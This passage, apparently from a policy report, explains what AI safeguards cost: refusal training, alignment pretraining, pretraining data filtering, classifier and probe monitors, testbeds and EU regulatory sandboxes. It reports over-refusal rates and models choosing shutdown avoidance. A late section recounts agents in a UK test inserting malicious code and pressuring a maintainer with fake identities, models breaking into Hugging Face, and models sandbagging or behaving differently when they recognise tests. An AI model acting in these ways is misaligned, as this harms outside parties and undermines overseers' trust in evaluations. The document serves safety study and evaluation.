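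The table also shows a limit to SAVeR²'s success in preserving capability. The seven-billion-parameter model used in the capability tests has safety scores that match those of the version trained without harmless requests. It kept nearly all its skill at maths and programming but wrongly refused almost half of the harmless requests in these benchmarks. These requests are deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Still, a developer who reported only the capability scores would miss most of what users lost. Separate filters can also block legitimate requests, so a developer needs to test the model with and without them to find what caused the refusals.

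### Adding safety examples to pretraining

Developers can also work on safety before fine-tuning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model behaves better if its pretraining text includes stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with synthetic documents of this kind making up about 1% of the text. They then described high-stakes situations and asked each model to choose between two actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

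The ordinary model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against its developers' intentions, 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. The documents described situations like those in the test, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. After both models went through the same fine-tuning and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the other.

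The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last tenth of training, or in a short extra stage at the end, the average was 47%. Adding them late also lets a developer improve an existing model without repeating its pretraining. Each full training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers could not repeat runs to see how much scores vary by chance, and part of the two-to-four-point loss may be noise. The choices between two written actions also show only what a small model predicts an AI would do, and a capable system may act differently when it can use tools.

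### Removing hazardous knowledge from pretraining

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and anyone who can download the model can fine-tune it to stop refusing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out. They filtered text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data in two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms from a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in, which covers about 92% of the pretraining documents.
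2. A small language model reads the rest and removes those it judges hazardous.

The second stage needs far more computing per document but handles only about 8% of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that it used 0.83% of the FLOPs needed to train their 6.9-billion-parameter model. The share of processor time was larger, at about 14%. Filtering took 2,880 processor-hours (80 processors for about a day and a half), compared with the 20,000 that Tice and colleagues give for training a model of the same size on a similar amount of text. The computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so its share would shrink for a larger model trained on the same data.

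The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology but showed no overall loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. They also resisted tampering. After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps, they still fell well short of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

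Filtering can still remove useful knowledge. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more blocked terms, even if the document was harmless. Much of the hazardous material also has legitimate uses, so a vaccine researcher would find the model less helpful. This loss is deliberate, and average test scores on unrelated subjects do not reflect it. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

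A filtered model can also use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology. A further training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of such text prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The same weakness could be useful if the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer could give only approved researchers access to a database of the missing biology.

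## What does it cost to run safeguards on a deployed model?

Besides training a model to be safe, developers can check its inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. A classifier scores how likely each request or answer is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. These checks take computing, delay answers, and add to the false refusals the model learned in training. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic cut the extra computing for one such safeguard from about 24% of the computing the model itself uses to roughly 1%, by its own estimates. False refusals are now rare on average, but they remain much more common for people with legitimate questions about chemistry or computer security.

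### How the checks work

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier built at Anthropic that updates its score after every token and stops the answer once the score crosses a threshold. Users can therefore start reading before the model has finished writing.

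The simplest way to build a classifier is to give an ordinary language model written instructions. This takes little development, but every check uses a full language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a checker as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of running the service. Fine-tuning a smaller model takes more work at the start but less computing afterwards.

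Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned their classifiers on examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Including the permitted topics improved robustness by over 40% with the same limit on false refusals. A developer who lists only forbidden topics therefore blocks more legitimate requests than necessary.

### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff at the AI developer Reflection AI, using a classifier for detecting attempts to use the company's Beam model in cyberattacks. They chose one threshold to flag at most 1% of the harmless sessions in a calibration set and another to flag at most 5%, then tested both on new data.

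| | Higher threshold (1% target) | Lower threshold (5% target) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Legitimate security requests flagged | 2.00% | 5.73% |

Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service handles a million coding sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and the rates in the table apply. The higher threshold catches 80 attacks and interrupts about 900 legitimate sessions. The lower one catches 94 and interrupts about 5,600, or about 340 more legitimate sessions for each additional attack caught. If attacks were ten times as common, that figure would fall to about 34.

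Kramár and colleagues at Google quantified this judgement when they built a similar classifier for Gemini. They chose thresholds that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Ordinary traffic got the most weight because attacks are very rare. The weights also allow a much higher false alarm rate for security professionals than for everyone else. The classifier they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of short security questions.

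### Anthropic's 2025 system

Anthropic's researchers designed their first prototype safeguard mainly for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. An improved version covering the same subjects refused only 1.74% and stopped more attacks in automated tests. Most of the prototype's false refusals therefore came from poor design rather than from a necessary trade-off with robustness.

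The 2025 system with the best-known figures covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the 5,000 conversations tested, which was not a statistically significant increase.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the system's inference overhead at 23.7% by applying Anthropic's customer prices for models of each size to the average length of 1,000 real exchanges. Requests averaged 19,323 tokens and answers 607, so about 97% of the text the classifiers read came from requests. A service with short requests and long answers would probably have a lower overhead, because developers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

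Some users are refused much more often than average. On 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times the increase in refusals they cause on average. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broader knowledge test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so a developer can reduce false refusals by spending more on computing.

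### How the 2026 system cut the computing

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. The team first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless without the request. The exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the previous safeguard.

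To reduce the computing, they put a small classifier in front of the large one, an arrangement called a cascade. The small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the large one, which decides whether to block them. Because a flag from the small classifier leads only to a second check, it can be cautious without causing many refusals. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs c, and the small one passes on a share p of the traffic, then

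average cost = c + p.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic to it, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, compared with 1 unit for running the large classifier on all traffic. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the 0.43 units, so passing on less traffic would save little. Even if it passed on nothing, the average would still be 0.33 units.

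In practice, computing fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. An updated large classifier alone would have cut it by a factor of 3, so the cascade contributed a factor of 1.8, a little less than the 2.3 expected from this arithmetic.

Further savings required a cheaper first check. The researchers used a probe, which reuses work the model has already done. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a harm score. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes

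2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many as a probe. Yet probes can be fairly accurate. In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

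In the final 2026 system, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the large classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving the researchers report. They also found that the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did, so a system that blocked requests on the probe's score alone would probably refuse more of them.

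### What the 2026 figures mean

The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious failure if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the testers' target questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing (previous safeguard = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious failures | Test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous safeguard | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
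| Small and large classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system uses about 43 times less computing than the exchange classifier and 3.5% as much as the previous safeguard. If the previous safeguard added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as the 2025 system did, the new one would add an estimated 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computing, because the large classifier needs the same amount whichever model it guards.

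Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The 0.38% is an increase over the unguarded model in a small sample, while the 0.05% is the share of requests that the new system flagged in a month of live traffic. Per 100 million requests, these rates amount to 380,000 and 50,000 refusals. The table offers a closer comparison, in which refusals fell by about a third, from 73,000 to 50,000 per 100 million. Replacing the small classifier with a probe raised refusals by 14,000 per 100 million but reduced computing eightfold. Some refusals may have been correct because the requests were harmful.

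The evidence that the final system is safer than the earlier ones is limited. At the previous safeguard's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious failures. Testers found one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, in over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Kramár and colleagues at Google also tested a probe that passed uncertain cases to a larger classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlapped, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

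### Delay

A check that needs little computing can still slow the service. Alfano and colleagues tested their classifier, also a probe, on a server with four processors and 64 simultaneous users. The server released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared a processor with the model, the server produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

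Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%. But this takes 25% more hardware, so output per processor falls by about a fifth. Sharing a processor would be cheaper for an operator whose servers are already full.

Operators can also let the model continue without waiting for the probe, but the user may then see harmful text before the probe flags it. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that supports both approaches. Some probes can stop an answer before the next token, while others run separately and drop data when they fall behind so that they never slow the model.

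### Human review

The Frontier Model Forum notes that authorized Microsoft employees review some of the content that automated checks flag on the Azure OpenAI Service.

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, blocks 0.05% of them, and has a person spend three minutes reviewing each blocked request. The 50,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours a day, or about 360 people working seven hours each. At $40 an hour, wages would come to $100,000 a day, or a tenth of a cent per request received. If people instead reviewed the 5.5% of traffic that a probe passes on, the service would need about 39,000 reviewers a day. Human review is therefore affordable only after automated checks have cleared almost everything. Even then, three minutes is too long to wait in a chat, so a user whose legitimate request was blocked would normally get a refusal first and a correction later, if at all.

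### Why fixed costs weigh more on small providers

Some of the costs of a safeguard, such as training a probe, are the same however many people use the model. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on about a million labelled passages. Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of a model, although this is often quick. In Google's experiments, training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and the researchers had to design new kinds of probe to avoid this expense.

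Testing is another fixed cost. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their prototype and paid out $95,000, mostly in rewards for successful attacks. That comes to about a tenth of a cent per request for a provider with 100 million requests, but nearly ten cents per request for one with only a million.

Small providers can avoid much of the development work by using a ready-made classifier. Google's ShieldGemma models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. These need far more computing per request than a probe, so the provider saves on development but pays more to run the service. A company that uses another developer's model over the internet usually cannot use a probe, because it has no access to the model's activations. It must rely on the developer's safeguards or pay for a separate classifier.

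## What can a testbed measure, and how much testing is enough?

Many of the measurements so far are hard to compare because the researchers and companies behind them each chose their own data, hardware and baseline. A testbed can run competing designs through the same tests on the same equipment. It can measure accuracy, delay, energy use and common failures quite precisely. Measuring rare harms and effects on small groups takes far more test cases, and no number of cases can show how a system will behave in conditions the tests leave out.

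### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose the road authority sends its sign-reading software to a testbed. The testers need:

- the *system*, in the exact version the authority would install
- *data*, such as labelled photographs of signs that the developer has never seen
- *scenarios*, such as rain, glare or a sticker across the sign
- *metrics*, such as the share of tampered signs that the software reads correctly
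- *meters* that record processing time, memory and energy.

The authority receives a score for every configuration on every metric, each with a margin of error, and a log of versions and settings so that others can repeat the test.

A model that has trained on the test questions will score too well, so developers should not see them. In July 2026, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

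A testbed can easily omit measurements of how much computing a model uses. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish prototype that records the tokens and time a model uses as well as its scores.

### Facilities in Europe and the United States

The EU and its member states fund four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, one each for farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. The European Commission puts their budgets at €40 million to €60 million each. The facilities accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8 on a nine-level scale, roughly from a working prototype to a finished system. The cities facility offers traffic management platforms and digital twins (computer models of real places or equipment), according to Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities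 & Communities* (2026). Physical tests can reveal sensor faults and delays that tests on a set of photographs cannot, but they produce far fewer test cases per day.

Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues in Luxembourg have instead written software that assembles a testbed for each assessment (*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, 2026). The user fills in a questionnaire about the system, and a language model turns the answers into a profile that the user can correct. A tester then picks tests from a catalogue, and the software stores all the results in one format so that people can compare them. A company that influences the choice of tests can make its system look good by leaving out those it would fail. The software cannot prevent this, but it records the selection so that a regulator can see which tests were left out.

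As of October 2026, the catalogue had ten tests, covering subjects such as bias, resistance to jailbreaks and classification accuracy. None covers computing time or energy, although an earlier design from the same group, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), included energy efficiency among the properties to assess.

Part of the Luxembourg software has had a real trial, on an Italian start-up's assistant for writing data protection assessments. Some attacks in the StrongREJECT jailbreak test worked. The start-up added safeguards, and the assistant resisted more attacks in a second run. Buscemi and colleagues don't report figures for the improvement or whether the safeguards made the assistant worse at its job. The pilot included a test of how well the assistant completed assessments. Running it before and after the safeguards were added would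 have measured any loss in performance alongside the gain in resistance to attacks.

Mjölnir, a US testbed launched in April 2026, has a similar gap. It serves utilities and suppliers whose models help plan and run the energy system. They upload a model, and the platform attacks it to estimate how likely it is to behave incorrectly or expose sensitive data. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) says the platform's comparisons will show which model is most robust and by what margin. To see the tradeoffs that come with that robustness, a utility would also need each model's accuracy on ordinary data and its computing requirements.

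### Designing a trade-off experiment

To measure what a safeguard costs, testers should change the safeguard and hold everything else fixed:

1. Choose one base model, and fix its version, instructions and hardware.
2. Tune the settings on one set of data and keep another set for the final test.
3. Test the model with the safeguard off, then at several strengths.
4. Repeat each run, because a model may answer differently each time.
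5. Record accuracy, harmful outputs, false refusals, delay and energy for every configuration.

Testing a safety measure at several strengths shows how quickly the trade-off between safety and accuracy or computing worsens as the measure gets stronger. Recording all the measurements for the same configuration prevents misleading combinations, such as a lenient filter's accuracy reported with a strict filter's safety, which a customer could not get in one system.

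In step 2, testers must choose which settings to use for the protected model. Using the settings that suit the unprotected model isolates the safeguard's effect but can exaggerate the loss of accuracy, as happened with small batches in private training. Testers can report two results, one with identical settings and one with the best settings for each version.

False refusals and harmful outputs also need separate scores. NIST (2025) ran a pilot evaluation called ARIA, which counted a guardrail as violated if an application either released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. A chatbot therefore could not pass by refusing everything. But a single violation rate would not distinguish a chatbot that mostly releases prohibited content from one that mostly withholds permitted content.

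Even people can find such judgments difficult. In 111 of the 741 cases in the pilot's uncalibrated ratings, annotators could not tell whether a guardrail had failed. Judges should therefore apply the same rules to both versions, without knowing which one had the safeguard.

### Testing measures in combination

Suppose safety training makes a model refuse 3% of harmless requests, and a separate filter blocks 2%. Together they reject 3% if the filter blocks only requests that the model would have refused anyway, and 5% if no request triggers both. The benefits can overlap too. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks will together stop 99% if their failures are independent, but only 90% if the same attacks get past both.

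When safety measures are combined, the increases in computing may multiply. If privacy requires ten times as many training examples, and adversarial training makes each example take eleven times as much computing, using both takes 110 times the original computing. Adding the two increases would give only 20 times. One measure can also undo another, as differential privacy can undo group fairness.

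Five measures that are each on or off can be combined in 32 ways. If each measure can be off or set to one of three strengths, there are 1,024 combinations. Testers can reduce the 32 on-or-off combinations to 17 by testing the model with no measures, with each one alone, with each pair, and with all five. If the result with all five differs from the prediction from the pairs, they need to test combinations of three and four measures too.

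### How many cases?

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. These figures hold only if the tests are independent and resemble the cases of interest. Testing 3,000 rewordings of the same ten attacks provides much less evidence than testing 3,000 different attacks.

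Detecting a small loss of accuracy also takes many cases. A common rule of thumb is

cases per version ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the model's accuracy and d is the fall that the testers want to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when accuracy has not changed. For a fall from 90% to 89%,

16 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01² = 14,400 cases per version.

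A fuller calculation gives about 14,750. Detecting a two-point fall takes a quarter as many cases, because the number is inversely proportional to the square of d.

These figures assume that each version answers different questions. Giving both versions the same questions usually takes far fewer, because only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Suppose the safeguard turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by one point, and the number of questions needed is about

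8 × 0.03 / 0.01² = 2,400.

If 10% of answers changed between right and wrong, detecting the same one-point fall would take about 8,000 questions. Paired tests therefore help most with safeguards that change few answers.

Asking each question several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, but it does not replace asking new ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 450 of 500 questions right and the other 50 wrong. Repeating the test a hundred times would confirm its 90% score on those questions, but as an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions, the score would still have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way.

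Testing has gone far enough when further results are unlikely to change the decision. Suppose a buyer will accept an accuracy loss of up to three points. More tests would add little if the measured loss is one point, give or take half a point, but they are worth running if it is 2.5 points, give or take one, because the true loss could then exceed the buyer's limit. Testers should decide in advance when to stop, because stopping as soon as a result looks favourable makes false conclusions more likely.

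### Small groups and rare harms

A test with 14,400 people per version can detect a one-point fall in average accuracy. If a minority makes up 2% of them, only 288 people per version belong to that group, and the test would probably miss any fall in the group's accuracy smaller than seven or eight points. To detect a two-point fall, testers would need about 3,600 people from the group per version, which would require a random sample of 180,000 people per version. Recruiting extra people from the group takes much less work.

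Checking more groups produces more false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate for each group, a test of 20 groups will on average report one change even if the safeguard affected none of them. A surprising result for one group needs a second test on new data.

Testers can also seek out rare situations. If one road sign in a thousand is a no-entry sign on a motorway exit, a random sample would need about three million images to include 3,000 of them. Photographing those signs directly is much faster, and 3,000 correct readings would lower the upper bound on the error rate for such signs to one in 1,000. But testers can do this only for dangers they have thought of.

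A single test case can be expensive. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that a client had asked a company to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 30 could cost $1.5 million to $3 million. If a model failed to exploit any of the 30, the testers could conclude only that its success rate on similar flaws was probably below about 10%.

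### When cheaper tests change the conclusion

Testers also face tight deadlines. Some told Axios that they had only days to study a new model before its release, down from weeks in the past, and researchers often share a single connection with strict usage limits. They therefore have good reason to look for tests that need less time and fewer queries.

In August 2026, *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* by El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues examined whether such savings change the results. The study tested three open models on two benchmarks of social bias, one with 2,000 text questions and one with 1,998 questions about images. It compared a full test, which handled one question at a time, with versions meant to use less computing, for example by processing questions in batches, storing the model's numbers less precisely, or using fewer questions. The ranges below cover all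 six pairs of model and benchmark.

| Change to the test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Energy (full test = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | −0.35 to +0.25 | 0.22 to 1.15 |
| 8-bit numbers | −0.75 to +0.40 | 1.79 to 4.26 |
| 4-bit numbers | −7.05 to +1.10 | 0.83 to 1.14 |
| Half the questions | −0.32 to +1.28 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Half the questions, larger batches | −1.13 to +0.70 | 0.12 to 0.58 |

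Storing numbers in 8 bits barely changed accuracy but always used more energy, and in the worst case the test took eight times as long. Running time did not reliably predict energy use. With larger batches, one model finished the image benchmark 23% sooner but used 15% more energy. These results come from one type of processor and one set of software, so other systems may behave differently. Testers should measure a safeguard's energy use directly.

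The 4-bit results show how a single score can mislead. On the text benchmark, Google's Gemma 4 12B appeared slightly less biased when compressed to 4-bit numbers, but its accuracy fell by seven points. Half of the questions give enough information for an answer, and half deliberately do not. Gemma's accuracy fell by 14.4 points on the questions with enough information and barely changed on the others. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the reverse pattern. Its accuracy fell by 9.1 points on the questions that lacked information and almost didn't change on the others. Operators often compress models this way to save memory, so a testbed should test the compressed version if that is what people will use.

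Using fewer questions saved energy in proportion, but made the results depend more on which questions remained. El Kady and colleagues drew five overlapping subsets with half the questions and five with about an eighth. For one model on the image benchmark, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.8 points across the larger subsets and 2.9 points across the smaller ones. Testing both versions of a model on the same subset would remove some of this variation, but having few questions in each category, such as age or religion, would still be a problem. The full text benchmark has about 180 questions per category, while an eighth of it has about 23.

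El Kady and colleagues advise testers to reserve the full benchmark for final claims. A small, fixed subset can help engineers find obvious problems during development.

### Realism and containment

A test cut off from the outside world is safer but less realistic. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and it had switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

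Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. During a safety test the same month, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

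AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, but AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. Faulty instructions also led some agents to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed. AISI is now adding tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved within its rules.

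Testers can keep some realism by copying the websites and tools an agent needs into a closed network. This takes extra work, and the agent may detect that it is in a test if the copy has obvious gaps.

Test runs can also stop being independent. In this incident, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The ten runs therefore can't support a simple estimate that such behaviour occurs 8% of the time.

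### Models that recognise tests

AISI could not be certain when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models are learning to tell when someone is evaluating them. So if a newer model attacked less often in the same scenario, this would have at least two possible explanations. The model might be safer, or it might behave better when it recognises a test.

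Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, note that a test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Researchers have made a model do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping its scores on general tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the 3/n rule gives a bound only for its behaviour in tests. A thousand more clean results would lower that bound but provide no more evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

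A model that recognises a test can distort the measured trade-off in either direction. If it is unusually cautious during tests, it will seem to cause less harm than it does, which makes an added safeguard look unnecessary. It may also refuse more harmless requests than usual. Testers can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

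### From the testbed to ordinary use

Results can change outside the testbed even if the model behaves consistently. The ARIA pilot covered seven applications from five organisations, according to NIST. It tested them with fixed prompts, with people trying to break their guardrails, and with people using them normally. The table shows risk scores from 0 to 10 for two of the applications, where higher means riskier. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the applications did different tasks.

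| Application | Fixed prompts | People trying to break it | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |

Compared with normal use, fixed prompts made the meal planner look riskier and the travel planner look safer. The set had only eight prompts for meals and five for travel, so a larger one might have matched normal use better.

Some differences between a test set and real traffic are easy to correct for. Suppose a filter blocks 0.5% of ordinary requests and 6% of legitimate security requests. It would block 3.25% of all requests in a test set with equal numbers of each, but about 0.56% on a service where security requests make up 1% of traffic. The testbed can measure the two blocking rates, but the operator has to supply the service's mix of requests.

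Other differences appear only after release. Users learn to rephrase requests that a filter blocks, attackers look for new methods, and vandals may put stickers on signs in ways that nobody tried in the testbed. An operator can detect these changes by monitoring a trial with a small share of its users. If the system could hurt someone during the trial, the operator also needs limits on its use and a way to stop it quickly.

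## How does a regulatory sandbox work?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had proposed the idea and modelled it on clinical trials of new drugs. A company would try out a financial product on a small scale while the regulator watched and explained how the rules applied. Buscemi and colleagues report that more than 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes by the early 2020s.

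The financial sandboxes mostly helped companies whose products did not fit older rules. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, contrasts this with the approach of the EU, which wrote sandboxes into a new law to help companies comply with it. That law, the AI Act of 2024, sets strict rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the developer (which the Act calls the *provider*) must complete a conformity assessment, showing that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

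### Applying

Suppose a company with 20 employees makes the sign-reading software. The road authority will rely on it for safety when managing traffic, so the software counts as high-risk. Articles 57 and 58 of the Act set out the sandbox procedure but leave out much of the practical detail (the amended texts are in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*). Buscemi and colleagues filled in that detail by dividing the process into 29 activities, based on their own reading of the law because no official technical guidelines existed.

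The first two activities come before the application. A helpdesk at the national authority that runs the sandbox (the regulator, from here on) answers informal questions, and a questionnaire helps the company work out its risk category. A company would need only the helpdesk if its software posed minimal risk, but would have to redesign or abandon software that did something the Act prohibits.

The company can apply jointly with the road authority. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the regulator consider how innovative the system is, whether it is ready for testing, and whether the company can document what it learns. Under Article 58, the regulator should answer within three months, and small companies should pay nothing apart from exceptional costs.

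### Agreeing on a plan

The company and the regulator then agree on a *sandbox plan*, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. Article 57 does not require anyone to measure how much a safeguard reduces accuracy or how much computing it uses. Article 58 calls for sandboxes to support tools for testing qualities "such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", but it does not mention energy or delay. If the company wants evidence on these effects, it should propose the measurements while the plan is being agreed.

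It might propose comparing configurations B and D, since D reads more tampered signs correctly but fewer ordinary ones. Both could run for four months on images from real roads while staff keep reading the same images and making all the decisions. The plan would name the measurements to record, including processing time, and the events that would stop the trial.

Before testing starts, the company documents the software's design, the data it uses and the conditions in which it should work. The regulator then checks that the software matches this description. If the plan includes technical tests, the regulator also finds experts to run them.

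### Testing under supervision

Buscemi and colleagues describe two routes through the sandbox, although the law provides for only one kind. On the *core* route, the regulator inspects the company's controls, such as its records of changes to the training data and its arrangements for staff to override the software. The regulator compares these controls with standards and good practice and tells the company what is missing, without anyone testing the software itself.

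The *extended* route adds those tests. Experts turn each legal requirement into something measurable. For example, they might measure "robustness" as the share of tampered signs that the software reads correctly. They choose a recognised test method, set up the equipment, run the tests and discuss the results with the company and the regulator. The company can then change the software and repeat the tests.

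Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the routes with two invented companies. A start-up spends three months on the core route and then runs a six-month live pilot. A multinational on the extended route completes three rounds of testing in six months and begins a final evaluation in the eighth month. Real projects may take more or less time, and the regulator can extend a company's time in the sandbox.

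Testing in real conditions needs its own agreed safeguards. If the sign trial revealed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company would have to reduce it. If no effective remedy exists, the regulator can suspend the tests or remove the company from the sandbox.

### The exit report

At the end, the regulator gives the company an exit report describing the activities, the results and the lessons. On request, it also provides written proof of what the company completed successfully.

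For the road authority, the most valuable result may be the share of signs that have been tampered with, which no testbed could supply. Suppose the trial covers 10,000 signs and staff find stickers on ten of them. That is one sign in 1,000, well below the earlier threshold of one in 200, so B would do less harm than D even if errors on tampered signs were a hundred times as harmful as other errors.

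Other road authorities may never see this result. The regulator and the company must both explicitly agree before the exit report is published, and even the European Commission needs the company's consent to read it. Regulators must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or abstracts of those reports, covering incidents and lessons learned. But these could easily leave out the error rates another city needs, so that city might have to repeat the trial.

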